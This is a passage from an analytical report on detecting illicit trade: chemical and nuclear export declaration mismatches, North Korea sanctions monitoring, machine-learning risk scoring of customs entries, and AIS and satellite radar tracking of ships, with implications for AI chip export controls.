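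Differences between national rules can make two correct declarations disagree. The treaty exempts mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B chemical, but a state may set a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts every mixture above 10 percent and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing state uses the 30 percent limit and declares 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne difference is a discrepancy even though both states followed the treaty.

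In another example, the exporting state asks only companies that each trade at least one tonne to report. It declares 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares 2.6, because the missing exports came from companies below that limit. This discrepancy is an error, since the threshold applies to the country's total. A chip declaration that covered only large importers would have the same problem, because resellers often handle small lots.

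A single shipment can also produce several discrepancies. If one state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own chemical registry number, and the other declares the two ingredients separately as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, the OPCW records three mismatches, although the totals agree.

The OPCW also lists causes familiar from ordinary trade statistics, such as year-end shipments, transit countries and free ports. States once disagreed about what counted as an import. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the treaty's members agreed on definitions of "import" and "export" in 2008, partly to reduce discrepancies.

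### What the OPCW can do about a mismatch

Each year the OPCW sends every state with discrepancies a letter that lists them in a table. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) recommends that the national authority first check the table against what it declared, then look for patterns. If the state declared an import from one country, and another country declared an export of about the same amount to that state, both entries may describe the same shipment. The authority should then recheck its own sums, compare them with customs and license records, ask the companies, and contact the other government.

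That last step is often the hardest because some states cannot legally share a company's trade data with another government. The handbook suggests that these states might still give the approximate arrival date, the port and the means of transport, or ask their own company to contact its trading partner. The OPCW assigns each discrepancy a code so that officials can discuss it without naming the other country in an unprotected email.

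A state that finds no error can select "not identified" on the reply form, which confirms its original figures. If the other state does the same, the discrepancy remains. The OPCW can keep asking, but it has no customs officers to send to the port. Its routine inspections cover chemical plants, and the UK guidance tells companies that reporting their trade does not automatically make them subject to inspection. A member state can request a challenge inspection of another, but none did in 2024.

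In its annual report, the OPCW does not disclose how many of the 567 discrepancies states resolved or how many turned out to be violations. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision. The system may be most useful for making governments find traders they didn't know about. When a state receives a letter about an import it never declared, its officials can use the chemical, quantity and exporting country to look for the importer.

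When a member trades with a state outside the treaty, there is no second declaration to compare. For 2023, seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such states. In these cases the exporter needs a certificate in which the buyer and its government, who most need checking, promise to keep the chemical in the country and use it for peaceful purposes.

### Old software and possible uses of machine learning

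The OPCW describes no machine learning in its account of matching transfers, and subtracting one total from another does not require it. The organisation is still replacing its older software. A new version of its main declarations system was 40 percent complete at the end of 2024 and was due at the end of 2026. The OPCW had also paused work on a new analytics tool at about 60 percent. It launched an AI Research Challenge in 2024 and held a conference on AI with Morocco, but these concerned the treaty more broadly.

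Simple rules could already sort many of the discrepancies. A ratio of exactly 1,000 between two figures suggests that someone confused kilograms with tonnes, and equal and opposite gaps in consecutive years suggest a late shipment. A machine-learning program might find less obvious patterns. The reply form makes states choose a cause from a menu, so a few years of replies would supply over a thousand labeled examples for training. But the labels would come from the states under examination. A government that had hidden a shipment could blame the discrepancy on a drafting error, and the program would learn to classify similar cases as innocent.

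### Nuclear equipment and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA mainly checks nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, which its inspectors measure and count. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons program beside its declared facilities, member states agreed to report more. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) is the standard text for these commitments, which most states have since accepted.

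Under such a protocol, a state reports each export of listed nuclear equipment and certain non-nuclear materials, including heavy water, very pure graphite and parts for uranium centrifuges. It gives the item, the quantity, the date and the intended place of use in the receiving country. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), explains that a state reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter and files a "null declaration" if it exported nothing. The null declaration distinguishes a state that had no exports from one that failed to report, whereas a blank in the OPCW's letters could mean either.

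The importing state files no matching report. It has to confirm the exporter's information only if the IAEA asks and it has a protocol of its own in force. Iran, for example, stopped applying its protocol in 2021. The system saves governments work and avoids hundreds of clerical mismatches, but it depends heavily on the exporter. If the exporting state leaves out a shipment, deliberately or because a company never told it, the IAEA has no routine import declaration that would reveal the omission.

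The IAEA therefore looks for other evidence. According to an IAEA profile, one of its nuclear trade analysts compares declared transfers with other trade information, checking quantities, dates, places, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. If something suggests an undeclared transfer, the agency asks the state about it. As with the OPCW, the next step depends on the state's answer, although under the protocol the IAEA can also seek access to particular sites.

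Some of the other evidence is voluntary. In the 2000s, the IAEA secretariat proposed asking all member states for information on exports, refused export licenses and procurement enquiries, and for relevant information from commercial suppliers. Enquiries and refusals are useful because trade statistics don't record them. If a buyer asks five manufacturers for a special vacuum pump and all five refuse, no pump crosses a border, but the attempts may still reveal what someone is trying to build. This evidence is limited because companies and governments choose what to pass on.

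### Trade statistics as a map of industry

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has studied for years what open trade data can add. One of its surveys, *World Trade Data*, distinguished two kinds of source. International organizations and statistical offices publish national totals that cover the whole world and are often free, but don't name companies. Private companies sell records of individual transactions that include company names, but each service covers only one or several countries.

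The IAEA and the JRC tested a use for which national totals are good enough. Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018), in *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities*, explored an index called revealed comparative advantage, which measures how far a country specializes in a product:

RCA = (product's share of the country's exports) ÷ (product's share of world exports)

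If zirconium tubes made up 0.2 percent of a country's exports and 0.05 percent of the world's, the index would be 4. Any figure above 1 suggests that the country is relatively strong in the product. The IAEA could compare the index with the state's declarations about its industry, since the protocol also covers some kinds of manufacturing. The 2018 results were preliminary. A trading hub might also score highly without making the product. The IAEA could use the index to raise questions about a country's industry, but not to identify a suspicious shipment.

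HS codes are as troublesome for nuclear goods as they are for AI servers. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020*, which the JRC produced with two US national laboratories, therefore estimates two probabilities for each of 17 commodities. The first is the probability that goods under an HS code are a particular item on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. The second is the probability that trade in that item is relevant to nuclear activities. If the two probabilities for a code were 10 percent and 50 percent, then $100 million of trade under it would contain about $5 million of nuclear trade. The same calculation could turn trade in server codes into a rough estimate of AI hardware, but its accuracy would depend on both guesses.

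A newer edition of the atlas data is unsuitable for mirror comparisons. *Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026) uses United Nations trade data that a French research center had already reconciled, so each flow has one value instead of separate figures from the exporter and the importer. This suits a map of who trades what with whom, but it removes the disagreement that Epoch AI found between China's and Malaysia's figures, so anyone looking for diversion needs the original figures.

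None of this JRC work requires machine learning in the usual sense. The analyst in the IAEA's profile weighs the records and picks out the outliers herself. The IAEA has tested machine learning on other safeguards tasks, such as reviewing footage from surveillance cameras. Trade analysis is harder to automate because confirmed cases of secret nuclear procurement are rare, so a program has few examples to learn from.

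### North Korea, where one side declares nothing

Sanctions on North Korea were an extreme case of the problem, because the country publishes no trade statistics. From 2009, a panel of experts monitored the sanctions for the UN Security Council. It searched other countries' customs data for banned goods, which the Security Council had partly defined by HS code, and wrote to governments whose figures included them. Some replied that their officials had confused the country codes for North and South Korea. As in the OPCW's system, an alarming entry could be a typing mistake, and only the government that made the entry could easily check.

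Resolution 2397, of December 2017, limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year and required supplying states to report their deliveries every 30 days. But many tankers loaded from other ships at sea, and nobody reported those cargoes, so the panel had to rely on satellite images and data on vessel movements, supplied largely by member states.

Its report of March 2020 included a US estimate of tanker deliveries to North Korea in the first ten months of 2019. Analysts had counted the deliveries and multiplied them by the ships' capacity, but didn't know how full the ships were. North Korea had received about 1.4 million barrels if each ship was a third full, and about 3.9 million if each was 90 percent full. The range was too wide to measure the trade, but even the lower figure was nearly three times the annual limit. China and Russia, the only countries that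 reported significant deliveries, had questioned similar estimates and asked for more evidence.

Coal smugglers instead declared their cargo under a false origin. In 2017, ships carried North Korean coal to the Russian port of Kholmsk, and other vessels took it from there to South Korea with forged certificates of Russian origin. South Korea's customs service announced in August 2018 that three companies had brought in about 35,000 tonnes of coal and pig iron. Its import records listed the shipments as Russian goods, so investigators needed the ships' movements to establish where the coal came from.

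Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the mandate ended on April 30. That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The report drew on members' intelligence, vessel movements, satellite images and open-source research. It concluded that Russian ships had carried up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition out of North Korea in 2024, and that Russia had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined petroleum, twice the yearly limit.

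Neither government has an interest in declaring this trade correctly, and Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022. The old panel could write to Moscow as a UN body and, if it received no answer, record that in an official UN document. The new team consists entirely of governments that support the sanctions. It can publish without Russia's consent, but Russia has little reason to answer its questions and can dismiss its findings as the claims of hostile states.

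## Scoring individual customs declarations with machine learning

Yearly totals rarely show which shipment caused a mismatch. Customs services hold the individual entries behind the totals, but they have to decide which ones to inspect while the goods wait at the port. When Kim, Tsai and colleagues published *DATE* (2020), most tax authorities still used fixed rules to decide. A machine-learning system instead scores each entry, and officers inspect those with the highest scores.

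### One entry, from declaration to inspection

Kim and colleagues used import declarations from Nigeria. Each declaration lists the importer, the customs broker, the customs office, a country, a ten-digit product code, the quantity, the gross weight, the value with and without freight and insurance, and the tax due.

The program turns these fields into features that it can compare across entries:

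- value per item and value per kilogram, which reveal prices unlike those of similar goods;
- tax due as a share of value;
- the importer's history, with a warning mark for the tenth of importers whose past entries most often proved fraudulent;
- similar marks for brokers, product codes and countries of origin.

The Nigerian records do not include the full route of any shipment. A system with access to cargo documents could add the routes and use them to detect goods that took a detour through a free zone.

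The model gave a fraud score of 0.985 out of 1 to a Nigerian entry for a used Toyota Venza worth $16,863, on which the tax due was less than 0.18 percent of the car's value. It gave a score of 0.0001 to an entry for a used Toyota Camry worth $4,673, on which the tax was between 12 and 17 percent of the value.

An officer then checks the high-scoring car and its papers. If the importer understated the value, customs collects the extra duty and records the fraud and the amount recovered. The entry then becomes a training example for the next version of the model. Customs can also start by asking the importer for information about an entry instead of doing a physical search. Baker Donelson's *Trade Enforcement Continues to Escalate* predicts that AI screening will lead US customs to send importers more CF-28 forms, which are used for these requests.

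### Learning from past inspections

DATE is a supervised model, so it learns from cases whose outcome officials already know. Nigeria was an unusually good place to build one because its customs service inspected nearly every import. Kim and colleagues had 1.9 million entries from 2013 to 2017 and kept the 276,440 from 2017 for testing. Of these, 2.24 percent were illicit, mostly because the importer had understated the value.

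The model first builds 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests to an entry, and the results combine into a rule such as "gross weight over 100 kilograms and quantity over 5". Every entry therefore matches 100 rules, one per tree.

An attention network then learns how much weight each rule deserves. The weight depends on the importer and the product, since a low price per kilogram may be normal for scrap metal and suspicious for phones. Finally, the model makes two predictions, the probability of fraud and the extra revenue from an inspection. Training minimizes the errors in both together:

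loss = fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

The table shows the results for the version that ranks entries by probability of fraud.

| Share of entries inspected | Precision | Recall | Share of recoverable revenue collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

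Precision has to fall as officers inspect more entries, because inspections eventually outnumber frauds. Even a perfect model could reach only 22.4 percent precision at a 10 percent inspection rate. Kim and colleagues' advertised figure of 49.3 percent of revenue from inspecting 1 percent of entries comes from a second version of their model, which ranks entries by expected revenue and has a precision of 82.3 percent.

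Ordinary decision trees found fraud nearly as well as DATE. At a 1 percent inspection rate, their precision was 90.0 percent, but they recovered only 24.6 percent of the revenue. DATE's more complicated design mainly helped it find the frauds that cost the most revenue.

A fault in the data may have made the test too easy. For illicit entries, the Nigerian system supplied the values officers had corrected after inspection, not the values importers had first declared. The model could have learned to recognize traces of those corrections, which don't exist in new entries. Kim and colleagues ran some checks for this problem and planned a live trial at two ports that handle about 41 percent of Nigeria's trade flows.

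The World Customs Organization (WCO) offered DATE to its members in 2020 (WCO, *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model*). It later published a simpler tree-based model for training officials. In a test on 100,000 synthetic declarations, that model found 79.9 percent of illicit entries with a precision of 20.8 percent, so about four in five alarms were false (WCO, *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course*, 2022). These figures may not hold for real trade because the declarations were synthetic.

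### When officers inspect only a few entries

Few customs services inspect as much as Nigeria's did. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) cites data from 90 countries, around 40 percent of which physically inspect less than 5 percent of entries. The paper reports that supervised models performed fairly steadily when officers inspected more than 30 percent of entries, but much worse below that.

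GraphFC tries to compensate by learning from uninspected entries too. It builds a network that connects each entry to its importer and its product code. Two entries by the same importer are two steps apart, so information about one can influence the score of the other. If officers caught an importer twice last year, its uninspected entries also become more suspicious.

The model first learns from all entries, inspected or not, to give connected entries similar numerical descriptions. It then uses the inspected entries to learn which descriptions are associated with fraud and with high recoverable revenue.

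Singh and colleagues tested it on data from three unnamed countries. They hid 95 percent of the inspection results from the models during training, then measured how well each model chose 5 percent of entries to inspect.

| Country and overall fraud rate | DATE: precision / recall | GraphFC: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1.2% | 3.3% / 12.9% | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| B, 4.1% | 5.7% / 11.5% | 20.0% / 40.5% |
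| C, 8.2% | 47.2% / 24.9% | 53.5% / 28.2% |

The network helped a lot in country B and slightly in country C. In country A, where fraud was rarest, it did no better than DATE, although a variant of GraphFC reached 3.9 percent precision and 15.2 percent recall. At that precision, about 96 of every 100 inspections would have found no fraud.

Country B's data resemble the Nigerian data in number of importers and fraud rate. With only 5 percent of the labels, DATE had a precision of 15 percent in Country B when officers inspected the top 1 percent of entries, compared with 93 percent in the original Nigerian test. Much of DATE's apparent accuracy probably depended on nearly complete inspection records.

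### Searching without known cases

Unsupervised methods look for unusual entries without using any inspection results.

*Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (Datta, Muthiah and colleagues, 2022) applies machine learning to US import bills of lading from 2015 to 2017, which include the carrier, ports, HS code, weight and quantity. The program compresses each bill into a short list of numbers, then creates false bills by changing some details at random. It learns which combinations of details are normal by learning to distinguish real bills from false ones, which is called a contrastive method. A new bill that looks more like the false ones gets a low likelihood and goes to an analyst.

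In six tests, the program trained on two months of bills and searched the next month's. Its average precision, which combines precision at every possible alarm threshold, was between 0.98 and 1.00. But the data contained no known timber crimes, so Datta and colleagues created anomalies by changing one category and one number in a bill. These made up 20 percent of each test, but real violations are much rarer, and a smuggler would choose details that look normal. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that only some anomalies are relevant to an investigator.

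Another common method, Isolation Forest, splits the data repeatedly at random values. An unusual entry is separated from the rest after fewer splits than an ordinary one. In the Nigerian test, where officers had checked the answers, the method's precision was only 5.6 percent at a 1 percent inspection rate, because most of the unusual imports were legal. That was better than the 2.24 percent expected from random selection, but far below DATE's precision.

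More recent studies have the same weakness. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, screened 100,000 trade records for chemicals restricted by an environmental treaty. He found 1,351 records with unusual prices and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. The program also detected a burst of very large trades in early 2021, which he links to a new US law. This suggests that the program can detect changes in trade, but companies can also respond to a new law legally, and the study does not establish how many of the flagged shipments were illegal.

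Bin Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) reports 89 percent precision and 92 percent recall for a model that flags falling prices and rising volumes. The study used United Nations trade totals, which contain no inspection results, so the precision figure cannot mean that 89 percent of the alarms were confirmed as fraud.

Analysts also test the first digits of declared values. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share that begin with the digit d follows Benford's law:

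share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent values often don't reproduce this pattern. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, found that world aluminium trade roughly followed it while East Asian exports did not, and treated the difference as a sign of likely fraud. That conclusion is too strong, because standard prices and contract sizes can also distort first digits. Honest imports of AI servers would fail the test if most consignments contained one server at around $400,000, because far too many values would start with 3 or 4.

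### What inspection records leave out

A model trained on inspection records also learns the inspectors' habits. Suppose officers have always searched small importers and never searched a large electronics company. The records will contain many frauds by small importers and none by the company, whether or not it is honest. The model will then send officers back to the small importers, and their findings will appear to confirm its scores. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

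In testing GraphFC, Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding inspection results at random. Customs officers don't choose entries for inspection at random, so a model trained on their records might do worse than GraphFC did.

The usual remedy is to reserve some inspections for entries that the model didn't select. Officers can pick these entries at random or choose those with the most uncertain scores. The Institute for Basic Science, the Korean research center where part of the DATE team worked, reports that this practice, called exploration, makes a system more stable as fraud patterns change. The institute suggests adjusting the amount of exploration to the model's recent performance and to how much trade has changed.

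The Nigerian results allow a rough estimate of how many more frauds customs would miss in the short term if it made some inspections random. At a 5 percent inspection rate, officers would check about 13,800 of the 2017 entries. If they chose a tenth of these at random, they would give up the 1,380 lowest-ranked inspections. DATE's recall rose by 14.4 percentage points between the 2 and 5 percent inspection rates, or about 2.4 points for each half percent of entries. Officers would therefore miss at most about 150 more of the roughly 6,200 frauds, while the random checks would find about five others. Customs could use the random checks to estimate how much fraud the model misses, but the estimate would be rough because it would rest on about five cases.

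Random inspection helps only if the officers report what they find. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) studied Madagascar's main port, where the rules required declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random, and found that some inspectors handled certain brokers' declarations far more often than random assignment would predict. Those declarations had a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors reported fraud in them less often and cleared them faster. The lost tax revenue came to about 3 percent of all taxes collected. When a third party took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation appeared.

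A model trained on that port's records would rate the corrupt brokers as low-risk. An official who could alter risk scores directly would not need to corrupt the training data. A customs service can reduce both dangers by logging every change to a score or assignment and having a second team recheck some cleared shipments.

### Language models that read declarations

Language models can use the written description, which most scoring models ignore, to suggest an HS code for a product. A customs service can then compare that code with the one on the entry. *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture* (2026) describes an industrial system for predicting HS codes.

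Predicting exact tariff codes is still difficult. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) adapted a Llama model using US customs rulings. The model chose the correct ten-digit US code in 40 percent of cases and the correct first six digits in 57.5 percent. Newer models may do better, but at that accuracy a disagreement between the model and the importer would usually be weak evidence that the declared code is wrong. The model is more useful when it disagrees by a whole chapter, for example when the goods are described as a computer but the declared code is for electrical connectors.

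*Intelligent Automation for FDI Facilitation* (2025) proposes an assistant for Malaysian officers who check claims for tariff exemptions. It would use Google's Gemini model to compare items with customs orders, tariff schedules and lists of eligible goods, and give officers links to the relevant rules. A similar tool could read a shipment's invoice and packing list and look for contradictions, such as a packing list that gives a server's model number when the customs entry describes a power supply.

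If the seller writes the same false description on every document, the documents won't contradict each other. A model given the description "adapters" will correctly assign the code for adapters. It would need a price, a weight, an X-ray image or the seller's product catalog to flag the description as possibly false.

### The White House's "AI Detective Border"

In its August 2026 report on transshipment, the White House proposed combining several of these methods in an "AI Detective Border" to help US customs catch importers who hide where goods were made to avoid tariffs. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) notes that the administration's own tariffs, which differ between countries, increase the incentive to do this.

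The White House describes a single platform with four main functions:

- anomaly detection, for unusual routes, prices or origins;
- link analysis, for connections between companies;
- capacity validation, which compares a factory's exports with what it could plausibly produce;
- mirrored-flow verification, a form of mirror comparison.

Computer vision would also compare X-ray images, container markings and packaging with the declared cargo. Capacity validation is probably the most useful addition to the methods above, because production capacity is harder to fake than an invoice.

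How much of this exists is unclear. In June, a Washington Times article (2026) described the system as "now being rapidly deployed". Two months later, the White House report still called it "being developed", though other passages describe its functions in the present tense. Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* also says it is under development, and Baker Donelson calls it proposed.

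The White House says US customs already uses AI in its targeting systems, cargo scanning and anomaly detection. The agency is also working with Tru Identity, a New York company that automates trade compliance, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*.

The White House also reports that customs identified 323,677 shipments with discrepancies after release in the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. The associated revenue assessments rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. These figures do not measure the effect of the AI tools. Higher tariffs gave importers more reason to cheat and increased the duty on many discrepancies, and the White House attributes the results to stronger use of existing powers. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet rigorously measure the net effect of its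 policies.

Recall would be especially hard to calculate because the total that the system should catch is unknown. The White House cites estimates of suspected transshipment that range from $40 billion to $303 billion a year and use different definitions. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would create a smaller trial of anomaly detection at US customs and require the agency to report measurable results to Congress. Such a trial could at least establish how many alarms lead to confirmed violations.

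For AI chips, the larger problem is that the Detective Border would examine only goods entering the United States, so it would not check a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China.

### What BIS uses

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a different task and works with different data, including license applications and US export filings. US customs can hold a suspicious shipment while BIS decides whether it needs a license. BIS does not appear to have publicly described a machine-learning system that scores those filings, or to have published any precision and recall figures. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2022 that BIS needed much better technology to enforce export controls.

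The recent changes Baker Donelson describes mostly involve legal measures and staffing. BIS has tightened its licensing decisions, added conditions to licenses and brought more enforcement actions, and the firm expects BIS to receive money for more special agents. The Justice Department is building a fraud division around data analysis. According to Cooley, the division's priorities include sanctions evasion as well as tariff fraud, so some of its tools could eventually help in export cases.

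BIS could still borrow methods from customs. A program could compare each export filing with the license, the buyer's earlier purchases and the usual price of the product. To cover the route from Taiwan to Malaysia, BIS would need those governments' customs entries.

### Why AI chips are a harder case

DATE trained on about 64,000 illicit entries, but US prosecutors have brought only a few chip-smuggling cases, and smugglers may already have abandoned the methods used in them. Governments could pool what they know, and the Institute for Basic Science has proposed a platform that would let customs services with little data learn from others. Even then, the examples would mostly come from smugglers who were careless enough to get caught.

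Price is also a weaker clue here than in tariff fraud. A company that plans to divert a server has little reason to understate its value at the first purchase, so the declared price per kilogram will look like that of any other AI server. DATE's revenue prediction would be of little use where servers enter duty-free, because an inspection would recover hardly any tax.

The customs declaration for the first leg of a diverted shipment may be correct. The rack of Nvidia chips that Gigabyte traced to Shanghai had left Taiwan legally for a customer in Malaysia. If a Malaysian officer had opened the crate on arrival, he would have found what the entry described and recorded the import as legitimate. A model trained on that record would have learned to treat similar imports as safe. To prevent this, customs would have to correct the label once investigators found the rack in China, but no such evidence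 ever emerges for most diverted servers.

A new importer might still deserve attention. In the Nigerian test, with officers inspecting 5 percent of entries, DATE caught 90 percent of the frauds by importers absent from its training data. Chip smugglers can set up new companies too, but legitimate data center developers also do this.

Scoring is more likely to work when the servers leave Malaysia, because the exporter may then have to lie about the product, as someone did with the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized. If the declared value is false too, officers can still check the weight, the X-ray image and the company's history.

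## Tracking ships and air cargo

A false description can be copied from an invoice into every later document, but a ship still has to go to the place where it loads its cargo. Most large ships broadcast their positions by radio, and analysts use recordings of these signals to check where oil, coal and other bulk goods came from. The method is much less useful for AI servers, which are light for their value and often travel by air.

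### What a ship broadcasts

Ships' officers use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) mainly to avoid collisions. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, requires it on all passenger ships and on other ships over 300 gross tons, as Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026). Each position message gives the ship's identity number, speed, course and location (normally from its GPS receiver). A ship sends one every two seconds to three minutes, depending on its type and speed. It also broadcasts its draft (how deep the hull sits in the water), which the crew enters by hand. Anyone with a receiver can record the signals, and companies sell worldwide data from satellites and shore stations.

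AIS messages do not record port calls, so analysts infer them. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) count a port call as starting when a tanker slows to below 1 knot and ending when it speeds up again. They assign each stop to the nearest port, but exclude stops that are 50 kilometers or more from that port or last under three hours. The resulting list of ports and dates describes the ship's voyage.

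### Checking a certificate against a track

A bill of lading names the ship, the loading port and usually the date. If the ship was 2,000 kilometers from that port all week, the document is false. If the ship was there, its draft can help show whether it took on cargo. A rough formula for the added weight in tonnes, with all lengths in meters, is:

added weight ≈ 1.025 × length × breadth × 0.85 × change in draft

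The 1.025 is the weight of a cubic meter of seawater in tonnes, and the 0.85 allows for a hull that is narrower at the ends. A coal ship 180 meters long and 30 meters wide that arrives with a draft of 6 meters and leaves with a draft of 10 has gained about 19,000 tonnes. The cargo may weigh more than that, because ships pump out ballast water as they load. The estimate also depends on the crew having entered accurate numbers.

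A ship's papers can name the correct loading port and still give a false origin for the cargo. When ships took North Korean coal from the Russian port of Kholmsk to South Korea, their tracks would have matched their papers. Only the tracks of the ships that had brought the coal to Kholmsk would have revealed the false origin.

### When the signal stops

A crew that wants to hide a port call can switch off the ship's AIS transmitter. But ships with nothing to hide also disappear from the record, because satellites receive AIS poorly in some coastal waters and governments can restrict the data from shore stations. Comparing a ship with others nearby is one way to tell the difference. If receivers picked up dozens of other ships in the area while one tanker was silent for two days, the tanker's transmitter was probably off or broken.

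Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues instead ask what a tanker could have done while it was not transmitting. They studied about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year from 2017 to 2023, and counted a gap between signals as long if it exceeded 99 percent of that ship's gaps. Every tanker has some long gaps by this definition, and suspicious and ordinary ships had them on a similar share of trips, so the location of a gap is more informative than the gap itself.

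For each long gap, the program finds the nearest port in a sanctioned country and calculates the average speed needed to go there and then reach the place where the signal resumed. Suppose a tanker stops transmitting 150 kilometers from an Iranian oil terminal and reappears at the same spot 30 hours later. To visit the terminal, it would have had to travel 300 kilometers at an average of 10 kilometers per hour, or about 5.4 knots. If 15 percent of recorded tanker speeds that year were that low, the gap scores 0.85 out of 1.

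This calculation leaves no time for loading, which can easily take a day for a large tanker. If the ship in the example had spent 24 hours at the terminal, it would have had six hours to travel 300 kilometers, which no tanker can do. Some visits with high scores must therefore have been impossible.

Tanker crews can also hide the origin of oil by pumping it from one ship to another at sea. The program looks for these transfers by finding two tankers whose gaps overlap in time. It extends each ship's last known heading in a straight line and checks whether the lines cross at a point both ships could have reached. This is weaker evidence than a gap beside an oil terminal, because ships turn and the lines of unconnected ships will sometimes cross in busy waters.

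### How much oil the hidden tankers carry

The program combines these scores with port calls in sanctioned countries and unusual movements, such as detours and erratic speeds. It also uses the ship's age, its flag state's safety record, the size of the operator's fleet and how often the ship sits idle. A clustering method then sorts all tankers into two groups. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call the more suspicious group "dark ships". This group averaged 555 tankers, about a quarter of the total.

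They checked the result against ships that shipping analysts and journalists had already named. Each case was one ship in one year, and the model identified 35 of 42, a recall of 83 percent. A version without the AIS data identified only 23. Satellite photographs confirmed several cases, including a tanker called *Roma* that loaded at Iran's Kharg Island in August 2022 with its AIS off. The list contained only suspected ships, so it cannot be used to measure how many innocent tankers the model flagged.

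That number could be large, because the clustering method always produces two groups, however few tankers are evading sanctions. In 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil and before the embargo on Russia, the suspicious group made up 29.7 percent of the fleet, more than in any later year. The group probably includes many tankers that are merely old and belong to small companies.

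The study estimates that dark ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month from Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Syria. In an earlier version, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimated 7.8 million. Both figures depend on the assumption that every tanker sailed full, which the researchers could have tested using the draft recorded in AIS data.

The paper describes the 9.3 million tonnes as nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports, and also as 7 percent of all crude exports in the UN's trade database. These shares can't both describe the real market. The paper says that ships carry over three-quarters of traded crude, so 7 percent of the total would be at most about 9 percent of the seaborne trade. Many countries probably don't tell the UN how their exports traveled, which would make the recorded seaborne total far too small and the 7 percent share more believable.

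The timing of the trade is better supported than its size. Iran was the main source until 2019, and Russia overtook it after the embargo and price cap of December 2022. Estimated exports by dark ships more than doubled in January 2023.

### Finding silent ships with radar

A ship with its AIS off still reflects radar. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared five years of satellite radar images with 53 billion AIS positions. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal ship appears as a bright spot on darker water. Their program marks a pixel as a possible ship if

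brightness > background average + n × background standard deviation

where the background is the surrounding sea and n is between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and period. A neural network then removes false detections and estimates each ship's length.

The satellite rarely takes its picture at the moment a ship transmits. The program therefore uses the AIS positions before and after the image to map where each broadcasting ship probably was, a technique it adapts from *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, a study of fishing boats. Each possible pairing of a broadcasting ship with a bright spot gets a score:

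score = probability that the ship was at that spot × chance that radar would detect it × agreement in length

The program accepts the best pairings first. Bright spots left without a partner are ships missing from public tracking.

Between 21 and 30 percent of transport and energy vessel activity was missing from AIS data, compared with 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing. The first range covers cargo ships and tankers, but it is not an estimate of smuggling. Most of the missing transport and energy vessels were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, and Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that many may have been broadcasting normally.

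Radar detection is reliable for large ships. To measure recall, Paolo and colleagues took ships whose AIS signals placed them inside an image within two minutes of its capture. Radar had detected more than 95 percent of those over 50 meters long. To estimate false detections, they counted detections that matched no AIS signal in remote waters with good AIS coverage, where few ships sail. Even if all of these were errors, only about 2 percent of all detections would be false.

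Matching is less certain for any individual ship. Paolo and colleagues calculated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in the images, then set the minimum score so that the program made 17 million matches. This should give roughly the right total even if some pairings are wrong. The satellites also passed over each place only every 6 to 12 days, so they would miss most transfers between ships. The study excluded the first kilometer from shore, where most ships load.

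*Watching Trade from Space* (2026) uses radar to observe the ports themselves. At Russia's western ports, the ratio of radar activity to AIS-recorded tonnage roughly doubled, a rise of 0.786 on the logarithmic scale used for trade gaps. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.063), and slightly stronger using port calls (p = 0.040). The ratio rose because AIS activity fell, and it was highest after the December 2022 embargo. The paper interprets this as ships loading with their transmitters off, but does not estimate how much oil they carried.

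### False positions and jamming

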